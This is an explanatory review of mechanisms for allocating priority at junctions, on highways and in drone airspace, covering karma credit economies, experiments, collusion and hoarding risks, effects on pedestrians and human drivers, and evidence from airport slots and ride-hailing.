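Payments between drivers still favour people with more money, because a rich driver can afford to buy priority every day. Carlino and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same number of credits each week or month instead. Karma also lets drivers earn credits back by giving way.

Without either money or repetition, a designer can do little to stop drivers from exaggerating. Hylland proved in 1980 that when there are three or more possible outcomes, a rule that is strategyproof and always helps someone when it can do so without hurting anyone else must amount to picking a person at random and giving them what they want most. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) start from this result in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*. They argue that repeated encounters make it possible to avoid this limit, because drivers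 then compete with their future selves as well as with each other.

In a single round, for example, four cars each hold 9 karma and meet in pairs at two junctions. Each car places a sealed bid no higher than its balance, and the higher bidder goes first. The winner's payment can be split equally among all the cars or go directly to the car that gave way.

| Car | Bid | Result | Balance if everyone shares the payments | Balance if the rival gets the payment |
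| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (meets 2) | 5 | Goes first | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Waits | 11 | 14 |
| 3 (meets 4) | 3 | Goes first | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | Waits | 11 | 12 |

The winners pay 8 karma between them, so everyone gets 2 back in the shared version. Because the total stays at 36 either way, the system can run indefinitely without new credits.

Karma has no value outside the system. A driver's reason to save it is that a high bid today may leave too little for a more urgent trip later. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, write this as a choice of the bid b that maximises

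−u × L(b) + α × E[V(u′, k′)].

Here u is the driver's current urgency and L(b) is the chance of losing with bid b, so the first term is the expected loss from waiting. V is the value of entering the next encounter with urgency u′ and karma balance k′, and E denotes the average over possible outcomes. The driver gives the future a weight α between 0 and 1.

A driver's best bid therefore depends on what others bid and how much karma they hold, which depends on their past bids. The researchers look for a stationary Nash equilibrium, in which no driver gains by bidding differently and the bids leave the distribution of karma across the population unchanged. They prove that at least one such equilibrium exists in a very large population, whatever the average amount of karma. It is an open question whether there is only one, and whether drivers who learn by trial and error would reach it.

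They then computed equilibria for a population whose urgency is usually 1 but occasionally rises to 10, often with some warning. When drivers gave the future a weight of 0.98, they bid little on ordinary days and more on urgent ones. Drivers who were low on karma and expected an urgent trip soon bid nothing, to save for it. In simulations with 200 drivers and 1,000 encounters each, the results came close to those of an all-knowing dispatcher who always favours the more urgent driver. Priority was also spread far more evenly under karma than under the dispatcher.

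These results depend on how much drivers value the future. A driver who doesn't value it at all bids all their karma at once. If payments go to the rival, one driver then ends up with all the karma, and chance decides nearly all other encounters. Sharing the payments among everyone gave better results at every level of foresight tested, though the difference was small when drivers cared a lot about the future.

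Karma bidding is not truthful in the way a VCG auction is. A bid of 5 might come from a driver in a great hurry or from one with plenty of karma to spare. Elokda and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much if the more urgent driver still wins in equilibrium. This assurance is weaker than strategyproofness because it relies on other drivers bidding roughly as the theory predicts.

### In what sense karma is fair

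The 2025 paper by Elokda and colleagues defines fairness with a measure called long-run Nash welfare. For each user, take the average gain over a long period compared with never getting access. Nash welfare is the product of these gains, or equivalently

log(gain of user 1) + log(gain of user 2) + … ,

with weights if some users have stronger claims than others. Multiplying all of one user's urgencies by ten adds the same constant to the sum for every possible allocation, so it doesn't change which one is best. A person who describes every trip as an emergency gets no more than one who calls every trip ordinary. What counts is how urgent a trip is compared with the same person's other trips.

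The paper illustrates this with 9,000 commuters who want to use a highway's priority lanes, which hold 20% of its capacity. Some commuters have the same moderate urgency every day. Others are usually relaxed but have a very urgent trip one day in eight, so their average urgency is the same. If the operator always served the most urgent trips, the steady commuters would never get into the priority lanes, because very urgent trips would always fill them. With the allocation that maximises Nash welfare, the occasional very urgent trips get more of the best departure times, and the steady commuters get more of the other times in return. Everyone is better off than without priority lanes.

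Elokda and colleagues prove that this allocation is also an equilibrium of a karma system if there are so many users that no individual affects the price of priority, and if the limit of one place per trip constrains users to a similar degree. The second condition holds, for example, when priority is so scarce that people use it only for their most urgent trips. When it doesn't hold, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare may give some users less than an equal share, and those users could get more by exaggerating how often they are in a hurry.

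An equilibrium may also fail to exist. If a small group wants only an unpopular departure time, it can get that time every day for very little karma and still accumulate more. A cap on balances can help, but it makes the model more complicated.

The theory treats people's patterns of urgency as fixed, but a commuter who knows that karma will get them through on a bad morning may leave home late more often. The researchers list this as an open problem. Their fairness measure also does not correct for inequalities outside the system, such as some people travelling much further than others, unless the operator gives those people a larger share of the karma.

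### Four hundred people bidding karma

The drivers in these models calculate perfectly, unlike real people. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism on 400 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace.

The participants played in 20 groups of 20. Each started with 9 karma and could hold at most 18. In each of 50 rounds, the program paired each participant at random with an anonymous opponent and showed them how urgent their own need was. They had 10 seconds to bid. The higher bidder paid the bid and scored points equal to their urgency, the lower bidder scored nothing, and everyone shared the payments. Participants with higher final scores earned larger cash bonuses, and average earnings were $9.61.

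The researchers varied the distribution of urgency and the bids allowed. In half of the groups, urgency was 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the other half, it was 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the average was 3 in both cases. Half of the groups could bid any whole number up to their balance, while the other half could bid only zero or half of their balance.

In 19 of the 20 groups, participants scored higher than the average expected from coin tosses. The gains ranged from −0.9% to 17.3%, averaging about 5% in the groups with frequent moderate urgency and between 9% and 10% in those with rare high urgency. If the more urgent person had always won, the gains would have been 33% and 50% respectively, so participants achieved only between a sixth and a fifth of the possible gain. Simple and full bidding did not differ significantly overall, although simple bidding with rare high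 urgency gave the best results.

The main mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. The lowest-scoring participants bid about the same whether or not their need was urgent. Participants whose bids were on average within one karma of the equilibrium bid got almost the full gain the theory predicts, and those who were off by three still did better than they would have with coin tosses. Training or prior knowledge seems to help a lot. In a session with 28 graduate students from a game theory course, the median gain was 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants under the same rules.

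The paper reports that karma was better than random allocation for 90% of the participants. This compares people by rank, so the second-worst tenth under karma, for instance, did better than the second-worst tenth in a simulation of coin tosses. Some of that 90% still scored less than they could have expected from coin tosses. The median result was 13% below that expectation in the second-worst tenth and 2% below it in the third-worst, so roughly a quarter of all participants fell short of it, though fewer than would have under random allocation.

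The worst tenth of participants did worse under karma than under coin tosses. Most of them had stopped playing, and the program kept bidding zero for them. Without these dropouts (23 of the 400), the worst tenth did about as well as under coin tosses. In a real traffic system, the equivalent might be drivers who never learn how karma works or never set up their bidding software.

The comparison by tenths calls for some caution because it was not part of the original plan. The researchers had planned to measure fairness by the spread of final scores, but later dropped this measure because it can rank one scheme above another that is better for everyone. A simpler scheme, which gives each person a fixed number of "urgent" tokens to use over the 50 rounds, did better in simulation. It achieved about half of the possible gain even when the number of tokens was badly wrong. But the simulated players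 used their tokens as honestly as they could, and nobody has shown that the online participants would have done the same.

### Second accounts and agreed bids

The experiment offers little evidence on manipulation by groups. Opponents were anonymous and changed every round, so two people had no practical way to make a deal. The researchers also admitted only one participant per block of internet addresses, which made it hard to play under two names. The 2025 paper does not list collusion or false identities among its open problems, but participants could benefit from both in some situations under the rules.

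An owner who registers a second account gets a second share of the payments. In the example with four cars, each car gets back 2 of the 8 karma that the winners pay. If the owner of car 2 registers another account that never bids, the 8 karma is split into five shares of 1.6, and the owner gets two of them, or 3.2. In a city with thousands of accounts, a second one would hardly reduce each share and would nearly double the owner's income. The car could then use whichever account had more karma. Idle accounts fill up quickly. In the experiment, the dropouts bid nothing, and their balances rose to the maximum of 18 and stayed there.

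In the theory, accounts with equal rights each get the same long-run share of a single resource, so an owner with two accounts could expect about twice the priority of a neighbour with one. Carlino and colleagues saw a similar problem with weekly credits and recommended tracking them by driver instead of by car, because rich people could otherwise get more by buying more cars. It's less clear what to do about a delivery firm whose vehicles have no drivers. If each vehicle has its own account, the firm can send the one with the most karma on the most urgent trip. If the whole firm has one account, its hundreds of vehicles have to share what a single commuter gets.

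The closest working example avoids much of this difficulty. Food banks in the United States bid "shares" for donated food, and the system redistributes the spent shares each day in proportion to the number of clients each food bank serves. A fake food bank would be hard to set up unnoticed. Anyone copying the system for traffic would need an equally reliable way to tell how many accounts a person or firm should have.

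Drivers can also agree to bid low. Suppose car 1 bids 1 instead of 5, and car 2 bids 0. Car 1 still goes first. If everyone shares the payments, cars 1 and 2 end the round with 19 karma between them instead of 17, and cars 3 and 4 have 17 instead of 19. The partners can swap roles the next time they meet. Two strangers in a large city would rarely meet again, but commuters who use the same junction every morning might, and so might vans from two firms that serve the same streets.

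Paying the rival directly removes this particular gain, because each of the two cars receives whatever the other pays, so together they always have 18. It also leaves an idle account with only its starting balance. Sharing payments among everyone works better when drivers are short-sighted, but it rewards second accounts and agreed bids.

Neither payment rule prevents drivers from paying each other in cash. A ban on selling karma stops transfers between accounts, but a driver in a hurry could still pay the other driver a dollar to bid zero. The operator couldn't distinguish that bid from one by a driver with time to spare. If such deals became common, people with more money would again go first more often, which karma was supposed to prevent.

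## Effects on road users who are not part of the scheme

A driver who opens a second karma account takes priority from other account holders. Pedestrians, people who drive their own cars and residents of a street that a fleet starts using have no account and place no bids, so a mechanism can harm them without charging anyone for the harm.

The VCG payment charges a participant only for losses to other participants, so it omits losses to people outside the scheme. Suppose a car values crossing now at 10 cents and no other vehicle is near. Two pedestrians want to cross its path, and waiting costs each of them 6 cents. The operator receives only the car's bid, so the car goes and pays nothing. The car bid honestly, but the pedestrians lose 12 cents in total while the car gains 10. The online payment that Rey and colleagues designed has the same limit, since it covers only delay to other current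 and future bidders.

The operator can correct this by counting the pedestrians' 12 cents as a cost when it compares allocations. The car then waits, while a car that values crossing at 15 cents would cross and pay 12. Truthful bidding remains the best choice, as it does with the congestion cost in the vertiport auction. But the operator has to estimate the pedestrians' cost itself, because pedestrians who could state their own delay costs without paying would have an incentive to exaggerate.

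### Junctions shared with human drivers

Human drivers could not cross a junction that runs purely on reservations, because they cannot send requests. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) therefore adds ordinary traffic lights. The junction manager keeps the paths from lanes with a green light clear for any vehicle, and autonomous cars facing a red light can reserve the remaining space.

In one version, all lanes of a road get a green light together, and the roads take turns. When half of the simulated drivers were human, the human drivers waited slightly longer than the autonomous cars but no longer than at an ordinary traffic light. In the other version, only one lane at a time gets a green light, which leaves more space for reservations. With 5% human drivers, this version sharply reduced average delay, but "at a high price to human drivers". In light traffic, they waited longer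 than at an ordinary light. In heavy traffic, they waited less, because the ordinary light could not handle the volume.

Dresner and Stone argue that the benefit to 95% of drivers far outweighs the cost to the other 5%. That reasoning can justify a heavy burden on a small group. If 95 drivers each save 5 seconds and the other 5 each lose a minute, average travel time still falls.

Some designs deliberately put human drivers at a disadvantage. *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (Sharon and Stone, 2017) builds on the finding that an earlier protocol hardly improves on traffic lights until about 90% of vehicles are autonomous. The new protocol uses sensors to check which green lanes contain a human driver and lets autonomous cars reserve paths across the green lanes without one. This reduced delay for autonomous cars even when they made up 1% of traffic.

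To encourage people to switch at this early stage, Sharon and Stone advise cities to restrict human drivers' turns as much as possible and give autonomous cars the most freedom. This can greatly reduce capacity. With 10% autonomous cars and 600 vehicles an hour arriving in each lane, 5,075 vehicles an hour got through under these rules, compared with 6,309 when both groups had the same, moderately flexible turning rules. Sharon and Stone recommend the equal rules for cities that want to reduce congestion.

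### Pedestrians at automated junctions

Malcolm and Bogenberger's *On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure* (2026) points out that early research on automated junctions mostly ignored pedestrians and cyclists. Some newer designs include all road users. Leaving out pedestrians and cyclists makes some reported gains hard to interpret. For example, *Unsignalized Intersection Management Strategy for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Streams* (2022) reports average travel times 5% to 65% lower than under two other control methods, but leaves pedestrians to future work.

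The gains from coordination come partly from closing the gaps between cars, which pedestrians need to cross. *Stability-based analysis of autonomous intersection management with pedestrians* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) adds crosswalks to a reservation system. When the manager opens a crosswalk, cars whose paths do not touch it can keep moving. The manager decides what to open mainly by comparing queues, but it has to estimate the number of waiting pedestrians because they are not connected to the system. In simulations, shorter delays for pedestrians came with longer delays for vehicles.

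Who waits at a traffic signal depends largely on what the signal is designed to optimize. *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues* (2024) tests a rule that gives pedestrians a green light once they have waited for a set time. The signal could keep up with 700 vehicles an hour on each approach if the set time was longer than 60 seconds. In theory, vehicle capacity is highest when the set time is infinite, which means pedestrians never trigger a green light.

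*Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a system that first plans the cars' movements as if there were no pedestrians, then replans when one appears unexpectedly. *Autonomous intersection management with pedestrians crossing* (2022) proposes automated shuttles that carry people across the street, and the intersection manager schedules the shuttles and cars together. This makes pedestrians part of the scheme, but they have to wait for a vehicle to cross the road.

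### Fleets that choose routes together

Fleets can also slow other drivers through their choice of routes alone, without any auction or reservation. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) simulates 1,000 drivers who choose each day between a short road with little capacity and a longer road with more. The human drivers learn from experience but have personal preferences, so some keep taking the slower road. A central operator then takes over some of the vehicles, predicts exactly what the humans will do and sends its own vehicles wherever they will save the most time in total.

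A small fleet sends all its vehicles down the faster road, which slows the humans already using it. By a rough calculation from the model's formulas, the average trip takes about 15.1 minutes when all drivers are human. A fleet of 100 vehicles cuts its own average to about 14.2 minutes and raises the average for the other 900 drivers to about 15.3. Each fleet vehicle saves nearly a minute and each human driver loses about 15 seconds, so human drivers as a group lose more than twice as much time as the fleet saves.

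Once the fleet's share passes about 25%, its conflict with human drivers largely disappears. Crowding one road would then delay mostly the fleet's own vehicles, so the fleet spreads them out, and human drivers gain even more than the fleet does. The 25% figure applies to moderate traffic and the default spread of preferences. The result also depends on the fleet's goal. When Jamróz and colleagues tested malicious fleets that try to maximise human drivers' travel times, large fleets slowed everyone, including themselves.

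On more realistic maps, human drivers still lost time when the fleet's share was well above 25%. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles on the streets of Ingolstadt, Germany, in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. When 40% of the vehicles became autonomous and each learned to minimise its own travel time, the autonomous vehicles' travel times fell by 3.7% and human drivers' rose by 1.7%. Part of the difference from the two-road model may be because these vehicles learned separately, whereas the operator in that model plans for the whole fleet.

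### An exclusive club of three vehicles

Vehicles with different owners can also coordinate their routes. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles will not be strong* (Kucharski, Psarou and Descormier, 2026) shows that a few such vehicles can benefit while making everyone else worse off, even if each cares only about its own trip. The paper calls such a group a club.

Traffic models usually assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by switching routes alone. In a strong equilibrium, it is also true that no group of drivers can switch together so that every member gains. The difference hardly mattered for human commuters, who had no practical way to coordinate with strangers.

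In the simulation, 15 vehicles travel between the same two points at fixed departure times. Route 0 is shorter than Route 1, and a traffic light controls both. Ten vehicles are autonomous and can take either route. The other five have human drivers, who always take Route 0. The light's 50-second cycle normally gives Route 0 a green light for 21 seconds and Route 1 for 19. If at least three vehicles use Route 1, the light adapts overnight and gives 31 seconds to Route 1 and 9 to Route 0.

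Kucharski and colleagues simulated all 1,024 combinations of routes that ten autonomous vehicles could take. When all ten use Route 0, no vehicle gains by switching alone, and their total travel time is as low as possible. But vehicles 1, 5 and 6 all gain if they switch together, because three vehicles are enough to change the light. The table shows travel times in seconds for the vehicles whose choices matter, and the mean for all ten.

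| Vehicles on Route 1 | Vehicle 0 | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 5 | Vehicle 6 | Vehicle 7 | Mean of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 77 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 52 | 55.8 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 71 | 55.1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |

The scheme's three members save 15 seconds in total, while the other seven autonomous vehicles lose 98 seconds. Vehicle 0 alone loses 50. The five human drivers also lose time, because they stay on the route with the shorter green light.

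The mean travel time of the ten autonomous vehicles rises by 17%, from 48.3 to 56.6 seconds. The paper also reports an increase of about 30%, which includes the human drivers and averages each vehicle's percentage change, giving more weight to vehicles whose trips were originally short. Vehicle 0's travel time nearly triples, which alone adds about 12 percentage points to an average over 15 vehicles.

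Every member arrives sooner, so the club, unlike a bidding ring, needs no side payments. No member gains by leaving, because only two vehicles would then remain on Route 1 and the light would change back.

But the club can't keep others out. Vehicle 0 can cut its trip from 77 to 53 seconds by moving to Route 1. Vehicle 7 would also gain by joining, but not once vehicle 0 has joined, so the process ends with vehicles 0, 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1. The three founders are still faster than before the club formed, while vehicle 0 takes almost twice as long as it did then. Kucharski and colleagues call this outcome a strong equilibrium, but they describe checking only that no single vehicle gains by switching, and they leave the search for further clubs to later work.

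No such club can form if the light's timing is fixed. If a group moved to Route 1, the last member to drive through would have been at least as fast moving alone, because the road would have been empty. In a Nash equilibrium, no car gains by moving alone, so that member can't gain by moving with the group either. This argument fails with an adaptive light because additional cars can make Route 1 faster.

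The proof assumes that Route 1 starts empty, so it does not cover every road network. In Braess's paradox, opening a shortcut slows everyone down because each driver individually gains by using it. All the drivers could save time by agreeing to avoid it, even though no signal adapts. That agreement would harm nobody, whereas the club gains by taking green time from others.

Kucharski and colleagues designed the network to produce a club, so it shows that a club can form but not how often one would. In their account, a leader knows every vehicle's travel time under every combination of routes and invites the others to join. Real traffic varies from day to day, and human drivers would react to longer trips. The members also need some patience, because the old timing still applies on the first day and at least one of them gains nothing from the detour.

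The model also has no market. In the final outcome, vehicle 0 loses 26 seconds, while the founders together save only 13. If all vehicles valued time equally, vehicle 0 could therefore pay the founders to stay on Route 0. But such payments would reward vehicles for threatening to form clubs.

### Reserving capacity for outsiders

A green light for human drivers and a limit on how long pedestrians wait are both forms of reserved capacity. In the club's network, a guaranteed minimum green time for Route 0 would limit the harm. Fixed timing would prevent the club altogether, but the light could no longer respond to genuine changes in traffic.

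Sharon and Stone's sensors reduce the amount of reserved capacity that goes unused, but they also create a loophole. The manager treats a lane as containing a human driver if the sensors count more vehicles than reservation requests. Sharon and Stone note that a lost message can therefore make an autonomous car look human-driven, which is safe but may reduce efficiency. An owner could deliberately cause the same error by having the car send no request. The manager would then keep the car's path clear during the green light, and if reservations cost money, the owner would avoid paying.

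### Giving outsiders weight in the objective

Psarou and colleagues tested whether autonomous vehicles would do less harm if they took other people's delay into account. Each vehicle learns to minimise

own travel time + β × delay caused to everyone else,

where β is the weight on others. To measure the delay a vehicle causes, the researchers run the same day again without it and compare everyone else's travel times. With a weight of 1, this works like a VCG charge that also covers human drivers, measured in seconds instead of money.

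The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed compared with the period before autonomous vehicles arrived.

| Weight on others | Human drivers | Autonomous vehicles | All vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.7% | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| 0.1 | +1.1% | −3.8% | −0.9% |
| 0.2 | +1.0% | −2.5% | −0.4% |

A small weight removed about a third of the harm to human drivers. Psarou and colleagues say that the autonomous vehicles gained too, but the reported gain is far smaller than the variation between runs. Larger weights helped human drivers slightly more but lengthened total travel time.

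That last result is surprising, because a vehicle with a weight of 1 would do best by choosing the route that minimises everyone's total travel time. The learning method may be the reason, since a vehicle has to detect its effect in the sum of small changes to about a thousand other trips. In theory, human reactions can also undo the benefit. When human drivers choose their routes selfishly, autonomous vehicles that try to minimise total cost can lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged, and *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) gives conditions for each outcome. Human reactions cannot explain the Ingolstadt result, because the simulated humans had stopped learning by then.

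Owners have little reason to adopt such weights voluntarily. When only the 10% of autonomous vehicles with the most influence on traffic used a weight of 0.1, their trips became 0.2% longer, while the other autonomous vehicles' trips became 4.2% shorter. The operator would probably have to impose a charge on all autonomous vehicles.

Even charging each vehicle for its own effect would not reliably stop clubs. It would deter a club of exactly three, because each member is needed to change the light and would pay for the whole change. With four vehicles on Route 1, the light would still change if any one left, so none would pay for the lost green time. As with fleets, the operator would have to know who belongs to the group and charge it as a whole.

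### Monitoring travel times

Operators could look for clubs in travel-time records, but the harm may not show up in averages. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), human drivers lost time on some trips but were unaffected or saved time on others. Operators would therefore need separate figures for each type of vehicle and each pair of origin and destination. The effects can also be small enough to miss among ordinary daily variation. A 1.7% increase in travel time adds about 20 seconds to a 20-minute trip.

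In the four-vehicle outcome, no driver could save time by changing routes, so the operator could not detect it by checking for drivers who could. The operator would have to compare travel times with those from before the club formed, but roadworks or a new housing estate could cause similar changes. Holding the light at its original timing for several days would be a better test, because it would give the club's members a reason to return to Route 0.

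Travel times also leave out the effects on residents. Jamróz and colleagues mention that less time on the road could mean less noise and pollution, but none of these studies measures the effect on people who live along the routes. If Route 1, which is empty until the club forms, were a residential street, the new traffic would expose its residents to more noise.

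## Manipulation observed in working reservation and pricing systems

Driverless taxis use ordinary traffic lights, and no public road appears to have an intersection auction for autonomous vehicles, so nobody has had the chance to manipulate one with real money at stake. Delivery drones come closer, because rival firms already share airspace through automated systems. Those systems are new and lightly used, so most of the evidence on manipulation comes from older markets for airport slots, ride-hailing and radio spectrum.

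### Drone reservations in Europe

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664*, a country can designate "U-space" zones in which drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. An owner must request authorisation before each flight. A certified service provider accepts the request if the flight would not cross any authorised flight in space and time. Special operations, such as police and medical flights, have priority. Requests of equal priority are handled first come, first served, a rule still in force in the text as of 22 February 2026.

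Under the regulation, the owner first obtains an authorisation and then activates it when the drone is ready to leave. The articles on owners' duties and on authorisations set no fee, no limit on the number of requests and no penalty for an authorisation that the owner never activates. Seuken and colleagues predicted hoarding under these conditions.

An owner may also act as its own service provider, so a participant can help run the mechanism. Providers must exchange safety information with each other and treat all traffic data without discrimination. But a delivery firm that acts as its own provider might learn where its rivals plan to fly, and it would process its own requests.

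So far, drone operators in the European Union have had few reservations to hoard. FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* counts only one, limited U-space area in the EU, three and a half years after the regulation took effect. FLARM sells collision-warning devices and has criticised the design since 2021, so it is not a neutral observer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a lighter version, under which countries could drop the requirement to separate flights in advance where there are too few drones to need it, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace. Several member states and at least one trade association still had concerns after a consultation meeting on 15 July 2026, Unmanned Airspace reported. If the proposal passes, many zones may have no reservations until they become crowded.

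### Two delivery firms near Dallas

The United States has more traffic and fewer written rules. According to ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government presented to the United Nations aviation agency, service providers sign a governance agreement that the industry drew up with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) support. They share flight plans through compatible software, and the FAA reviews each provider's service. The FAA accepted the first two services, from the delivery firms Zipline and Wing, in July 2024. By June 2025, twelve providers had signed the agreement, and approved services were running in five states.

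The agreement also covers disputes and the admission of newcomers, according to Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025). One committee handles administration and another technical matters. Both are made up of representatives of the providers, some of which are delivery firms, with the FAA and NASA as observers. Existing firms therefore help decide how new rivals join.

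The best figures come from Flytrex, a delivery firm that shares airspace with Wing in two Dallas suburbs. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives the company's figures for January and February 2026. Flytrex reports that the two firms made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace, flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and had no airspace conflicts.

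That is good evidence that the software can keep two fleets apart at about 260 flights a day, or roughly 13 an hour at each site if flying lasted ten hours. The January figure was lower because traffic rose quickly between the two months.

The record does not show who gave way. A flight that waited ten minutes because a rival had filed first still counts as free of conflict. An outsider looking for hoarding would need to know how many plans each firm filed, changed and cancelled, and how long before take-off it filed them. Judging fairness would also require data on each firm's delays and detours. Neither firm appears to have published these figures.

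Filing order probably matters because each new plan has to avoid those already on file. Wu and colleagues cite research in which fleets' delays differed depending on when they filed their flight plans. CNA (2023), a US research organisation, built a simulation to study how first-filed, first-served affects fairness. This work relies on models, which the Dallas data cannot yet confirm or refute.

Airbus (2022) warned in a white paper that firms which now present themselves as "good actors" will look for advantages, some of them unfair, once competition grows. That has not obviously happened in Dallas, perhaps because two firms that meet every day can see what the other does and retaliate. Seuken and colleagues make a similar point about airlines, which are few and fairly alike, so the others can easily reprimand one that doesn't cooperate. But the researchers expect drones to have thousands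 of owners.

The rules for crowded airspace are also unfinished. The US government lists prioritisation among the features still to come, and ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* is meant to add priority, negotiation and "related fairness concepts" to the standard that the Dallas firms use. DroneLife (2026) reported that NASA and its partners are still studying what should happen when an emergency flight meets commercial drones.

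### The pending US rule

These flights go beyond the pilot's sight, and the FAA still approves them case by case. A general rule, Part 108, was not final on 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed the rule in August 2025, that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July, and that the legal deadline was 7 December.

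The proposal would shift some of the responsibility for avoiding collisions onto pilots outside the scheme. Drones now generally give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a pilot whose aircraft doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

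The rule might not make hoarding any easier to see. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, owners would have to record each flight's time, purpose and path, while data service providers would have to keep test results and software revisions. The fact sheet does not mention rejected requests or cancelled bookings. As in Europe, an owner could be its own provider. The government could still ask for more, since Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a report on the US system, lists deciding what data to collect among the next steps.

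### Flights that keep airport slots

Airports have had the hoarding problem for decades. At Europe's busiest airports, a coordinator gives airlines slots, which are permissions to land or take off at a stated time, at no charge. An airline that uses at least 80% of the slots in a series in one season can keep the series for the same season the next year. Otherwise, the slots return to a pool.

This rule stops an airline from holding slots without using them, but it also gives the airline a reason to fly nearly empty planes. A landing slot at 9 a.m. every Monday comes to 31 landings in a 31-week summer season, so the airline must make at least 25 of them. Once it has cancelled six, it has to fly all the rest or lose the series.

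Airport slots can be worth far more than the flights that use them. Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million in 2016 for one daily pair of slots at London Heathrow, or about $11 million for each day of the week. If ten poorly booked Monday flights lost $20,000 each, the airline would be spending $200,000 to keep Monday slots worth millions.

After British Mediterranean Airways dropped a route to Tashkent, it flew an Airbus without passengers between Heathrow and Cardiff for several months in 2006 and 2007 to keep its Heathrow slots. The purpose of the flights was obvious because the airline didn't sell tickets for them.

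The total scale is much harder to establish. In December 2021 Lufthansa's chief executive, whose company was lobbying for a looser rule, said the group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots. The European Commission answered that it had already cut the threshold to 50% and that airlines could apply for exemptions. Ryanair suggested that Lufthansa sell the seats cheaply rather than fly them empty. Nobody outside Lufthansa could check how many of the 18,000 flights it would have cancelled under a different rule.

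Counts of nearly empty flights don't show how many flights airlines operate just to keep their slots, either. The British government reported almost 15,000 international departures with no more than a tenth of their seats filled between March 2020 and September 2021, which newspapers called ghost flights. But Britain had suspended the 80% rule throughout that period, so airlines did not need those flights to keep their slots. Some carried cargo or brought people home. A flight operated to keep a slot may be half full, and such a count would miss it.

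A subtler method is to hold many slots by flying small aircraft. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) found in *Slot-Controlled Airports* that airlines were more likely to use small aircraft at airports with slot limits than at comparable airports without them, which is surprising if slots are scarce. Airlines could be doing this to keep their slots, but demand for frequent flights or for links to small towns could also explain it.

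During the pandemic, regulators responded mainly by changing the threshold. The EU suspended the rule in March 2020, brought it back at 50% in 2021 and returned to 80% in 2023. A lower threshold means fewer wasted flights, but it also lets an airline keep slots it isn't using. Some low-cost airlines objected to the suspension because they wanted those slots themselves.

To prevent hoarding, an airspace operator might take away future bookings from drone owners who don't use their current ones. The airport record suggests that some owners would then fly empty drones.

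### What slot trading and auctions changed

In theory, trading should help, because an airline that keeps a slot gives up the money it could get by selling it. In 1986 the United States began allowing airlines to buy and sell domestic slots at four busy airports. Ten years later, the General Accounting Office (1996) reported in *Airline Deregulation* that American and United had increased their combined share of the slots at Chicago O'Hare from 66% to 87%. The share held by airlines founded after deregulation had fallen from 6% to 1%.

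Two explanations fit these figures. The large airlines may have made better use of the slots, because each extra flight at a hub connects with many others. They may also have paid to keep competitors out, in which case a slot was worth more to them than the flights it allowed. Airline failures and mergers during the decade also contributed. The share alone doesn't show how much each cause mattered, but it casts doubt on Seuken and colleagues' assumption that drone firms would bid only to fly. The researchers also note that airlines have been seen filling capacity to obstruct a rival.

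Airport slots have rarely been auctioned. In 2008 the US government planned to auction a tenth of the slots at New York's three main airports. Airlines sued, an appeals court suspended the plan, and the government dropped it the next year. A smaller sale went ahead in 2011, when Delta and US Airways had to give up some slots in return for permission to swap others. The FAA admitted only airlines with few or no slots at those airports, and JetBlue and WestJet won. The sale brought in competitors, but that may have been due more to the restriction on who could bid than to the bidding.

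### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing firms raise fares when passengers outnumber the available drivers. Higher fares are supposed to draw in more drivers and discourage passengers who can wait. But the app counts only drivers who are logged on, so a group of drivers can create a shortage by logging off.

In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport pushed up fares several times a night. They waited together in a car park, logged off shortly before a flight landed, and logged back on once the fare had risen. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) had already reported drivers urging each other to log off, based on interviews with drivers in London and New York and more than a thousand posts on a drivers' forum.

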